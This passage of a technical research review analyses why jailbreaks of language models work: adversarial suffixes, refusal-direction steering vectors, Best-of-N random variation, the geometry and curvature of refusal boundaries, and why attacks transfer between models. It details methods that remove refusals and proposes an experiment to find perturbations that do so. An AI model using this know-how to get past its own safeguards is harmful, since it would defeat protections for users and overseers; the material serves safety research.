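| One suffix, tested on new prompts | 73% | 64% | 32% |

For German, a suffix can do nearly everything the vector does. In three other models, separate suffixes for each prompt succeeded on 97% to 100% of prompts. For refusal, the suffixes removed the usual refusal phrases but often failed to produce a harmful answer. The vector had the same weakness to a lesser degree, so part of the problem lies in the vector rather than the search. With 22 prompts, the difference between 50% and 27% is only five prompts.

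The suffixes generalised across prompts in both tasks. A single anti-refusal suffix led to harmful answers on 32% to 59% of new requests in three models, compared with at most 14% without a suffix. On the 22 prompts used to optimise it, Gemma's shared suffix led to harmful answers 45% of the time, compared with 27% for suffixes optimised separately for each prompt. Optimising on many prompts at once may stop the suffix from relying on details of any one of them.

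Akar also turned German suffixes back into vectors by measuring how each prompt's own suffix changed the activations at the template tokens. Adding the average of these 30 changes to every prompt, without any suffix, produced German answers 67% of the time, or 80% at double strength. Adding only the change from each prompt's own suffix produced them less often, 50% of the time, or 63% at double strength. So the useful part of the change is largely the same for every prompt, and the rest seems to make German answers less likely.

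This is the best evidence that a suffix can act as a shared shift, but these suffixes were built to do so. Each prompt's target was its own activation plus a fixed vector, so the search rewarded a shift and penalised overwriting. Ordinary GCG rewards only a response that opens by agreeing, which a suffix can produce by either shifting or overwriting the activation. Akar did not turn the anti-refusal suffixes back into vectors. Converting both these and ordinary GCG suffixes would show how much of a jailbreak's effect one shared vector can reproduce.

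### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

A jailbreak in ordinary language can surround or reword the request, so unlike a suffix, it can change the activations at the request's own tokens. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, most of them in ordinary language, on 352 harmful requests and four chat models.

For each effective jailbreak type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak. They measured the activations at the end of the instruction, in a middle layer. The differences for individual requests clustered by jailbreak type, so a given jailbreak changes the activations for different requests in similar ways. Even the differences from GCG suffixes formed a cluster, although each request had its own suffix.

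The vectors for different types mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. As with the 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues, this similarity is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because all the vectors start from the average of the plain requests.

The researchers took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from the model's activations while it responded. Whichever vector they subtracted, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average across all types, and for most vectors fewer than 5% did. After they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked. A vector from one type of jailbreak could therefore block jailbreaks that looked nothing like that type.

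However, any vector that makes a model refuse more would pass this test. Since a jailbreak vector points from refused requests to answered ones, subtracting it should act much like adding the refusal direction. The result shows that pushing the model towards refusal can undo all the jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks may have avoided refusal in different ways.

Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests tests the shift explanation more directly. This produced jailbreaks for 27% to 93% of requests, depending on the jailbreak type and model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. One fixed shift can therefore reproduce much of a written jailbreak's effect, but not always all of it. In Vicuna 13B, for example, one role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests as text, but its vector succeeded on only 50%.

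A single direction also does not explain which jailbreaks work best. Most of the successful ones lowered the similarity between the activation and a harmfulness direction, computed in nearly the same way as the refusal direction. But the jailbreaks that caused the largest drops, which hide the request among unrelated writing tasks, were not the most successful. A role-play jailbreak caused a smaller drop in Qwen 1.5 14B and succeeded on 97% of requests.

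The push along one direction predicts success well among GCG suffixes, but not across different types of jailbreak. Jailbreaks in ordinary language also seem to overwrite less through attention, since the handwritten one that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested was much less dominant than the GCG suffixes. They may rely more on changing how the model interprets the request.

### Repeated random variation

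Some attacks work on many prompts without a fixed text. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes N random variations of a request, for example by changing some of its characters, and succeeds if the model answers any of them. Its success on many requests shows only that random changes sometimes reach the boundary. The requests need not share a direction, because a different variation can work for each one.

Repetition makes random noise only a little more effective against a flat boundary. If the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary is normally distributed, the largest of 10,000 tries is typically just under four standard deviations, so Best-of-N can reach the boundary only if it is within about that distance.

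Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes each request by two barriers. One barrier, α, is the same for every variation of the request. The other, η, is random and changes with each variation. The probability that a response is unsafe is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where T is the sampling temperature and p can't exceed 1. If α = 2 and T = 1, a variation with η = 0 succeeds 13.5% of the time, and one with η = 1 succeeds 5% of the time. The random barrier follows an exponential distribution whose rate β depends on the request. Averaged over variations, the success probability is

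e^(−α) × βT/(1 + βT),

which is 6.8% for α = 2 and β = 1.

Biroli fitted this model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the input embeddings instead of changing the text. Five numbers per language model describe how the barriers vary between requests. In two Qwen models, the numbers fitted on up to 100 variations predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. An earlier formula was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

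The fitted barriers vary more across requests in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Qwen 2.5 3B. In the 7B model, a typical request has a success probability of about 1.2% per attempt, while requests one standard deviation easier or harder have about 7% and 0.2%. In the 3B model, the figures are 4.6%, 8% and 2.7%. A fixed shift should therefore leave more requests unanswered in the 7B model, unless it is large enough for the hardest ones.

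Biroli also tested whether the random barrier can be detected before the model responds. A linear probe on the activation at the prompt's last token predicted how much each variation raised or lowered the request's success rate, and explained 69% of the variance on held-out data. The probe used the same direction for all requests, after each request's average activation was subtracted. Changing the activations along this direction also changed the outcome.

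This supports the shift explanation in a setting with no search for a shared direction. The variations are random, but whether they help depends largely on their component along one common direction. Overwriting explains this less naturally, because small random changes to a request don't add a suffix or role-play that could take the request's place.

The main weakness is the automated classifier used to judge most of the results. In a human check of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, only 14% of those it flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, whose flags were correct 79% of the time, the barriers were higher but the model's predictions were about as accurate. The direction that the probe found may still reflect whether the model stops refusing more than whether it gives a harmful answer, the same gap that appeared in Akar's anti-refusal suffixes.

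## Whether the refusal boundary is flat or curved

No published study appears to have measured the principal curvatures of a refusal boundary or tested whether different prompts share curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did both for LeNet, where random vectors from a shared curved subspace fooled the network on most unseen images. The evidence on refusal is less direct and comes from second derivatives of a refusal loss, random shifts of activations, and the errors of linear estimates.

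Whether the boundary is flat or curved also depends on the layer. Suppose that a model turns an early activation (h₁, h₂) into a later one (z, h₂), where z = h₁ + h₂²/4, and that it answers when z exceeds 1. At the later layer the boundary is the straight line z = 1. At the earlier layer it is the parabola h₁ = 1 − h₂²/4, with a curvature of 0.5 at the point nearest the origin. An activation at the origin is one unit from the boundary at both layers, but a step of length 2 along h₂ reaches the boundary only at the earlier layer. After the final layer, the boundary between opening the response with a given refusing token and opening it with a given agreeing token is flat by construction, so only earlier layers can be informative about curvature.

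### Second derivatives of a refusal loss

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the boundary's curvature directly in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, which examines why steering vectors often fail. For refusal, they added a mean-difference vector v to the activations at one layer and defined the loss as the negative log probability that the response starts with "I", as many refusals do. They estimated the Hessian of this loss with respect to v, averaged over 12 prompts, at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

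The loss was far more sensitive in some directions than in others. In the refusal experiments, the largest eigenvalue was roughly 4 to 12 times the sixteenth largest. The team called the 15 directions with the largest eigenvalues "sharp". If the curved-boundary account applied to refusal and these were the shared curved directions, moving along them should make a language model answer harmful requests. The team tested something close to this by subtracting different parts of v while the model responded to such requests. The table gives the shares of full and partial answers.

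| Vector subtracted | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% full, 4% partial | 2% full, 6% partial |
| v | 56% full, 12% partial | 2% full, 31% partial |
| Sharp part of v, rescaled | 2% full, 40% partial | 0% |
| v without its sharp part | 66% full, 14% partial | 3% full, 37% partial |

The sharp part was the least effective, and the partial answers it produced in Qwen were incoherent.

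This counts against the curved model only weakly, because the Hessian of a loss does not measure the curvature of a boundary. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−2h₁)), so the boundary is the straight line h₁ = 0. On that line, the second derivative of the loss is 1 along h₁ and 0 along h₂, so the sharpest direction is the normal to a flat boundary. Azizi and colleagues show that their Hessian is the sum of two terms, and that the usually dominant one contains only first derivatives of the later layers. Their sharp directions may therefore mostly be those along which the model's scores change quickly. They also didn't measure at boundary points or restrict the Hessian to the tangent plane, and they ranked eigenvalues by absolute size, which mixes the two signs of curvature.

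Another of their results looks more like curvature. Adding v was supposed to strengthen refusal, but both adding and subtracting it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests. At layer 10 of Qwen, the rate was 78% without v, 44% after adding it and 68% after subtracting it. At layer 14 of Llama, the three rates were 62%, 24% and 38%. If there were a single flat boundary, either adding or subtracting v would have to move every prompt deeper into the refusing region.

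Several flat boundaries with different normals could explain these rates, and so could damage to the generated text. The team used high-strength vectors here and identified refusals mainly by key phrases. At that strength, the sharp part alone made 70% to 100% of responses incoherent. The sharp part is only 1% to 5% of v's squared length. After the team removed it, adding the rest of v raised Qwen's refusal rate to 98%, and subtracting the rest at a lower strength produced the most answers in the table. So most of v has opposite effects when added and subtracted, as a flat boundary predicts.

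The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues also seems to overlap little with the sharp directions. In Qwen, 0.44% of its squared length lay in the 15-dimensional sharp subspace, compared with 0.42% (15/3,584) expected for a random vector. In Llama, it was 1.30%, compared with 0.37% for a random vector.

### A closed boundary around harmful prompts

A flat boundary divides the space of activations into two halves. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) propose instead that harmful prompts lie inside a closed region, and that jailbreaks work by leaving this region, which they can do in many directions. They studied the last-token activations of about 32,500 prompts in Vicuna 7B, including jailbreaks made with seven methods. In two-dimensional maps of these activations, harmful prompts formed a cluster that overlapped with harmless ones, while jailbreaks mostly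 lay outside it.

To test the idea, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts at one layer by a distance r in a random direction. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the time. The refusal rate fell as r grew, with a sharp drop between 10 and 20 at layer 0. In deeper layers the sharp drop came at larger distances, which they interpreted as a larger safe region.

#### What a flat boundary would predict

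Vicuna's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift of length r typically has a component of about r/64 along the normal to a flat boundary. If that boundary is at distance D, a shift of length 64D crosses it about 16% of the time, and one of length 640D about 46% of the time. As with LeNet, random shifts can't cross a flat boundary more than half the time, so if the refusal boundary is flat, the refusal rate should decline gradually as the shifts get longer and level off above 50%.

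If the refusal region is a ball, refusals should collapse suddenly as the length r of a random shift increases. Suppose the ball's radius is 15 and the activation is 9 units from its centre. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre, so nearly every shift takes the activation out of the ball at a length of about √(15² − 9²) = 12. A sharp drop therefore fits a ball better than a single flat boundary. The level at which refusals settle for large r would distinguish the two shapes more clearly, but Gao and colleagues do not discuss it.

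#### Other explanations for the drop

Large random shifts may break the model. The team counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so gibberish would count. They also did not compare the shift size r with the length of the activations, so it is hard to tell whether a shift of 10 to 20 is small or replaces most of the original activation. In one example at layer 1, the model refused at r = 5 and complied at r = 30. At r = 80 it produced a fragment of a refusal, and at r = 100 it began writing a slide presentation. If all four shifts had the same direction, the refusing region could not be convex, because a straight line that leaves a convex region never re-enters it.

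Normalisation could also produce the drop without a closed region. Suppose that the later layers divide each activation by its length and refuse if its cosine with a fixed direction n is above 0.5. A harmful activation starts at 5n, with a cosine of 1. A shift of length r that is perpendicular to n reduces the cosine to 5/√(25 + r²), which is 0.71 at r = 5 and 0.32 at r = 15. Refusals stop at r = 8.7 in nearly every direction, much as they would with a ball. But the refusing region here is a cone that extends to infinity along n. (It is a cone of activations, unlike the cones of steering directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.)

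Pushing harmful prompts further along the refusal direction would test whether the refusal region is closed. If it is, a long enough push should move the prompts out the far side, and the model should answer. When Azizi's team added the refusal direction to Qwen and Llama, both models refused 100% of the time. So far there is no sign of a far side, though the push may have been too short to reach one.

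#### Overlap and separation in the maps

The maps themselves are weaker evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate with a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions. Linear probes also generally separate harmful from harmless prompts well. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports a clear linear separation between refused and answered prompts in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma models. The two results need not conflict, because Vicuna has had little safety training, the final layer is where we would most expect a flat boundary, and whether a prompt is harmful is not the same as whether the model refuses it.

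Gao's team also found that a ball containing 80% of the harmful activations contained fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations. A flat boundary could give the same result, since any attack that moves activations far enough from their starting points takes them out of the ball.

In Biroli's experiments with smaller random changes, the effect of a change depended largely on one common direction, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at short range. Both findings could hold if the boundary curves around the harmful prompts only at larger distances.

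### Linear estimates and token-sized steps

GCG uses linear estimates of the change in loss to choose tokens. The errors of such estimates give some information about curvature, and they usually grow with the length of the step. For example, if a step of length s changes the loss by −s + 0.5s², the linear estimate is −s. For s = 0.5, the estimate is −0.5 and the true change is −0.375. For s = 2, the estimate is −2, but the loss does not change.

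Swapping one token for another is usually a long step in embedding space. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took the candidate tokens that the gradient rated best and compared the gradient's ranking of them with their ranking by true change in loss. The agreement was only 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Penalising tokens whose embeddings were far from the current one raised it to 0.285. We would expect this improvement if the error grows with step length, as it does in the example.

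The comparison exaggerates how bad the estimate is, because it leaves out the many tokens that had already been ruled out using the gradient. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, found that swaps chosen with the gradient's help disrupted GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models more than random swaps did at the same positions. But they used the gradient only to pick 50 candidates and then tested each one. The random swaps had no such second stage, so some of the advantage must come from the testing.

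Linear estimates can be much more accurate for changes to activations than for token swaps. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled down the activation of one token at one layer while Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved maths problems. The median change in the log probability of the answer was within about 10% of the linear estimate. The experiment tested only one direction per activation, towards zero, and the median can be close to the estimate even when there are large errors in both directions. Still, the result suggests that the estimates did poorly for token swaps more because the steps were large than because of strong curvature everywhere.

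Attacks on embeddings give mixed evidence on whether the refusal boundary is flat or curved. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, report that attacks succeed two to three times as often with ten gradient steps as with one. The gradient may change direction between steps, or ten steps may simply move the embedding further.

None of these errors shows the shape of the boundary. A loss can curve along the normal even when the boundary is flat, as in the refusal-probability example, and a large error does not show whether the boundary bends towards the prompt or away from it.

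#### Soft tokens

A soft token is a weighted mixture of real tokens, which lets researchers take derivatives with respect to text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses soft tokens in a theory of paraphrases that fool a sentiment classifier. The theory uses one model's embedding to measure how much the meaning has changed, and a second model is the target. For a small change u to the text, the squared distance moved is uᵀBu in the first model's embedding and uᵀAu in the target's. If the first embedding may move by at most η, the target's can move by at most η√λ, where λ is the largest value of uᵀAu/uᵀBu.

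If A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(1, 4) and η = 0.1, then λ = 9 and the embedding can move by up to 0.3. A paraphrase can change the label only if the boundary is within that distance and the embedding moves toward it.

The theory assumes a flat boundary in the target's final embedding and treats both models as linear over the step. Its accuracy for real paraphrases therefore depends on how much the models curve over that step, and such curvature already makes the estimates for token swaps inaccurate. The theory would also miss the attacks the curved model describes, because a sideways step doesn't change the score to first order.

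### Curvature over weights and over inputs

Some research on the "landscape" of language models concerns their weights rather than their inputs. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all of a model's weights and measured its performance on benchmarks, including one of harmful requests. The scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left safety unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. But even a short step in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested.

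This resembles an image classifier that tolerates random noise but not a small adversarial perturbation. But neither pattern requires curvature. If a model with 7 billion weights had a perfectly flat boundary in weight space, random noise would still have to be about √(7 billion), or over 80,000, times as long as the shortest step across the boundary to cross it. The level floor of the basin also depends on scoring each response as right or wrong. The team found that the landscape was smooth when scores were based on probabilities, although they argue that thresholds don't fully explain the basins.

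A boundary can also be flat over the inputs but curved over the weights. For example, the score θ²x − 1, where θ is a weight and x an input, is linear in x for any fixed θ but quadratic in θ.

Chen, Wei and colleagues connect weight space and input space with an argument about the embedding layer, which has weight matrix W. Changing W by δ_W changes the embedding of an input x by δ_W x. If W can produce every possible embedding, some change δ_x to the input satisfies Wδ_x = δ_W x and so changes the embedding by the same amount. A model that is fragile to changes in W must then also be fragile to changes in its input.

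The argument shows that such a δ_x exists but not that it is small. If W = diag(1, 0.01) and δ_W x = (0, 0.1), then δ_x must be (0, 10), which is 100 times as long as δ_W x. δ_x also differs from prompt to prompt and usually corresponds to a soft token rather than a real one. So a sharp direction over the weights does not imply a short universal perturbation or a jailbreak that someone could type.

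The word "curvature" has a third use in this field. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measures the curvature of a prompt's sequence of words, which was at least 30% higher for adversarial prompts. This measure describes how irregular the text is, not the shape of a boundary.

### A test for shared curvature

The LeNet experiment could be repeated for refusal with existing methods. The activation at the last template token, in a chosen middle layer, is a good place to measure. The test would have five steps.

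1. **Choose a score.** Let F(h) be the log-odds of an agreeing opening, as a function of the activation h. F is negative while the model refuses.

2. **Find the nearest boundary point for many refused prompts.** DeepFool gives a first approximation. Further optimisation can then shorten the perturbation r until it is parallel to the gradient ∇F.

3. **Average the curvature.** Let P be the projection that removes any component along ∇F, and H the Hessian of F at the boundary point. The matrix to average over prompts is ‖r‖PHP/‖∇F‖, which is curvature multiplied by distance. Its eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues span the shared curved subspace.

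4. **Build the normal subspace.** This consists of the leading singular vectors of the unit normals r/‖r‖ for the same prompts.

5. **Try both subspaces on unseen prompts.** Draw random vectors from each subspace and from the whole space, give them equal lengths, and add each one and its negative to the activations. Generate complete responses and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, with incoherent text in a separate category.

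The Hessian never has to be computed in full. Its product with a vector u is approximately

Hu ≈ [∇F(h + εu) − ∇F(h − εu)] / (2ε)

for a small ε, which takes two gradient calculations. The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenvectors from such products alone. Azizi's team used 40 rounds of it on 12 prompts, which took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 prompts would take under six minutes, plus the time needed to find the boundary points.

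The curved model requires κ ≤ 1/2, so no eigenvalue for a single prompt should exceed 1. This provides a check on the third step, because a larger value means the search missed a closer point.

The nearest boundary point may be unlike any activation that a real prompt produces, which could affect the measured curvature. For images, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved less on average between two ordinary images than between an image and an adversarial one. Measuring curvature at a second set of boundary points, on the lines between refused requests and jailbroken versions that the model answered, would show whether the refusal boundary also curves less between real prompts.

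#### How to read the results

This test is easier to interpret for refusal than for image classification, because there are no other classes whose boundaries a vector could cross. A success rate above one half for random vectors would therefore rule out a single flat boundary. Since half of the vectors from the normal subspace would point away from the boundary, the comparison should also include the success rate when each vector is given whichever sign works better.

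| Result on unseen prompts | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A few singular values of the normals dominate, curvature is near zero, and v and −v rarely both work | Flat model |
| Curvature is clearly positive in the shared subspace, v and −v often both work, and these vectors beat those from the normal subspace | Curved model |
| The normals have no common subspace, and the curved directions differ from prompt to prompt | Neither |
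| v and −v both work, but curvature at the nearest points is zero or negative | Neither: the refusing region may have a second wall on the far side |
| Vectors from the whole space work as well as the others, or most responses are incoherent | Nothing: the vectors are too long |

Some prompts could also cross along shared normals and others along shared curved directions, which would be a mix of the first two results. Comparing the step size with the curvature gives a further check. If the average eigenvalue in the shared subspace is 0.5 (κ = 0.25 in the curved-model theorem), a sideways step of about 1.7 times the distance to the boundary should be enough to cross it. If the model starts to answer only at 20 times that distance, local curvature is not the reason.

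A positive result would still apply only to edited activations. To connect it with jailbreaks, researchers could measure how real jailbreak suffixes change the activation at the same layer and token, then calculate how much of that change lies in each subspace. A random change would keep about 6% of its length when projected onto a 15-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space.

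## Why attacks transfer between models

An attack built on one model often works on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this for image classifiers with the same geometry they use to explain universal perturbations. They argue that the decision boundaries of different networks curve towards an image along partly the same directions. Jailbreak suffixes sometimes transfer as well, but language models share no coordinate system in which their internal directions could match.

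### Shared curved directions in image networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's universal perturbation on five other networks. The table shows how often each perturbation, limited to an l-infinity norm of 10, changed the label those five networks gave a validation image.

| Perturbation made for | Average on the other five | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
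| VGG-16 | 62% | 56% (CaffeNet) | 73% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 61% | 54% (GoogLeNet) | 74% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-F | 50% | 42% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 72% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 50% | 40% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74% (VGG-F) |
| ResNet-152 | 47% | 46% (VGG-19) | 51% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 43% | 39% (VGG-16) | 46% (VGG-F) |

On average, a perturbation fooled the network it was made for on 84% of images and other networks on 52%. The perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53% of images. Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

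Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used principal angles to compare the curved subspaces of two networks. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Two planes in three dimensions always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle at which the planes meet.

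For LeNet and NiN, the first few principal angles were very small, far below what chance would produce. For example, the smallest angle between two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space is typically about 75 degrees. The researchers also plotted VGG-16's boundary near several images along one direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace. In most of the plots, the boundary curved towards the image.

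Shared curvature is therefore a plausible cause of transfer, but the paper reports no direct test, such as adding random vectors from LeNet's subspace to NiN's images. Overlap between subspaces also can't fully explain transfer, because overlap is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. VGG-16's perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 57% of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled VGG-16 on only 39%.

### Boundaries in nearly the same place

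In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain transfer by the overlap between the directions that fool different models, an account that doesn't need curvature. They counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of norm 5 or less could fool a small network that reads handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled a deeper network. Random vectors of norm 5 from the space that these perturbations span fooled the small network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about 2 out of 15.

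A shared space of 25 dimensions can exist even if the boundary has only one normal, because many perpendicular vectors can each have some component along it, as with the refusal cones. If a flat boundary is one unit away, up to 25 perpendicular vectors of length 5 can reach it, so the count depends on how large the attacker's budget is relative to the distance to the boundary. Tramèr's team also computed a separate set of directions for each image, whereas a universal perturbation needs directions that many images share.

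Their distance measurements bear more directly on transfer. In the direction of an attack on one network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attack of norm 5 goes far enough past the first boundary to cross the second. For most pairs of models, including pairs of different types, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. This was also true in random directions and in directions toward other images.

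Some attacks can be computed from the dataset alone, without a model. For example, the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 is the same vector for every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit a distance of 4 along this vector, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one.

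The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages, but these are averages of one model's activations. Another model has different activations, so its refusal direction is different too.

Transfer can fail even when both models are easy to fool. In one experiment, researchers altered two central pixels in each image of a 3 or a 7 so that their values had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Only a quadratic model can use this pattern; a linear model can't. Small perturbations fooled each model, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% had transferred between the same two types of model. Transfer failed on the altered digits because the models no longer relied on the same features.

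### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations generally can't unless the two models' representations line up. They prove this for a simple case.

Let network A compute f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H internal values and w is a fixed vector. Network B has the internal values Q⁻¹φ(x) and the fixed vector Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

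(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x),

which equals A's output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks in exactly the same way.

If we instead add the same vector δ to each model's internal values, A's output changes by w·δ and B's changes by (Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ). These two changes are generally different.

Suppose A has w = (1, 0) and an input gives φ(x) = (2, 1), so the output is 2. B is the same network with its internal values and fixed vector rotated by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (0, 1), so its output is also 2. Adding δ = (−3, 0) to A's internal values lowers its output to −1. Adding the same δ in B changes (−1, 2) to (−4, 2), which leaves the output at 2. Adding the rotated vector (0, −3) would lower B's output to −1.

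#### The size of the transferred effect

For a given length, the δ with the largest effect on A is parallel to w. The effect on B, as a fraction of the effect on A, is then

R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw and Q is a rotation or reflection. If Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. It has mean 0 and variance 1/H.

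Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4,096. R then has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and an average absolute value of about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012. The vector typically has just over 1% of its original effect in B, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. Even when the direction is right, the vector would have to be about 80 times as long to have the same effect in B as in A.

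R is extremely unlikely to be large. The probability that its size is at least t is no more than 2e^(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1. The typical size of R falls as 1/√H, so making the network four times as wide halves it. Only the probability that R reaches a given size falls exponentially with H, although Gupta and colleagues say that the harm does.

The proof assumes that the networks give the same output for every input. Two real chat models may respond alike to most ordinary requests and still respond differently to a gibberish suffix. So the proof shows how an internal attack can fail where an input attack succeeds, but it doesn't guarantee that a suffix will transfer between real models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

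### Tests on classifiers and soft prompts

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seed. The team optimised universal perturbations to get images of one class classified as a chosen other class. They added these perturbations either to the pixels or to the values at a hidden layer.

The pixel perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less well. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on the networks used to make them but rarely on others. Those at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Neither using up to seven networks to make a perturbation nor allowing larger perturbations improved transfer.

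The perturbations were probably much larger than the universal perturbations of 2016. Their l-infinity limits ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these is more than six times the 2016 limit. A change that large could contain a visible image of the target class, which any accurate classifier would recognise.

For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are freely optimised embeddings. They tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group shared an embedding size, so a soft prompt made for one would fit the others. Each soft prompt had 80 embeddings, and the team repeated every attack five times. The soft prompts almost never made another model in the group more harmful. Success varied widely between runs even on the attacked model, which the team lists as a limitation.

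Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several stages, giving 13 related models. Soft prompts made for one of these consistently worked on others, often with the same success rate.

For the same text, activations had an average cosine above 0.9 between related models and below 0.05 between independently developed ones. However, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models have the same pattern of similarities between texts. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves CKA unchanged, so we would expect a high CKA and a cosine near zero if one model's activations were a rotated copy of the other's. The scores are only weak evidence of this, because the paper's formula does not subtract the average activation,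 and a large component common to all texts would also give a high CKA.

### Refusal directions in different models

Suppose networks A and B from the proof are chat models and w is A's refusal direction. B's refusal direction is then Qᵀw, which controls refusals in B as well as w does in A, but subtracting w from B's activations would do almost nothing. Each model could therefore have a refusal direction that works for every prompt but is useless on the other model.

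A refusal direction shared across prompts can help explain why one attack works on many requests to the same model, but not, by itself, why the attack works on another model. For a suffix to transfer, the same text has to push each model along that model's own refusal direction. The reason must lie in how the models turn text into activations, which depends on their training.

Directions can be compared across image networks because the networks all receive the same pixels. The curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN, for example, are both sets of directions in pixel space, so the angle between them is meaningful. Language models share text as input, but text has no directions, and each model has its own embeddings, so a direction in one model can't be compared directly with a direction in another.

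Similar internal structure still seems to help text attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares pairs of models, drawn from 20 open models, by checking whether each prompt has the same nearest neighbours in both models' activations. A jailbreak's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on the other when the two models were more similar on this measure. No similar pair had low transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer.

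This is compatible with the split between inputs and representations, because two models can organise prompts in the same way and still have unrelated coordinates. Rotating a model's activations, for example, doesn't change which prompts are neighbours. A text jailbreak could then transfer between two such models while an activation vector could not.

Fine-tuned versions of one model also share the coordinates. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes probes that use only the original pretrained model's activations to predict which jailbreaks will transfer to its fine-tuned versions. The probes also worked for a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to train them.

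Transfer depends on more than how similar the two models are, since suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's own did. Attacks from almost any source model will transfer well to a target that is easy to jailbreak.

### Image jailbreaks of vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, a vision network turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector maps these into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them along with the text.

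In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 vision-language models. They optimised an image so that the attacked model would answer many different harmful requests. This always worked on the attacked model and almost never on any other, even when the two shared a vision network or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model needed, but still failed on models outside the group.

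Schaeffer and colleagues got partial transfer only between near copies of a model. On three models that differed from the attacked one only in having extra training data, the attack image raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. A version trained for three passes through the data instead of one scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. When the team attacked eight near copies of a target together, the resulting image usually transferred to the target almost completely.

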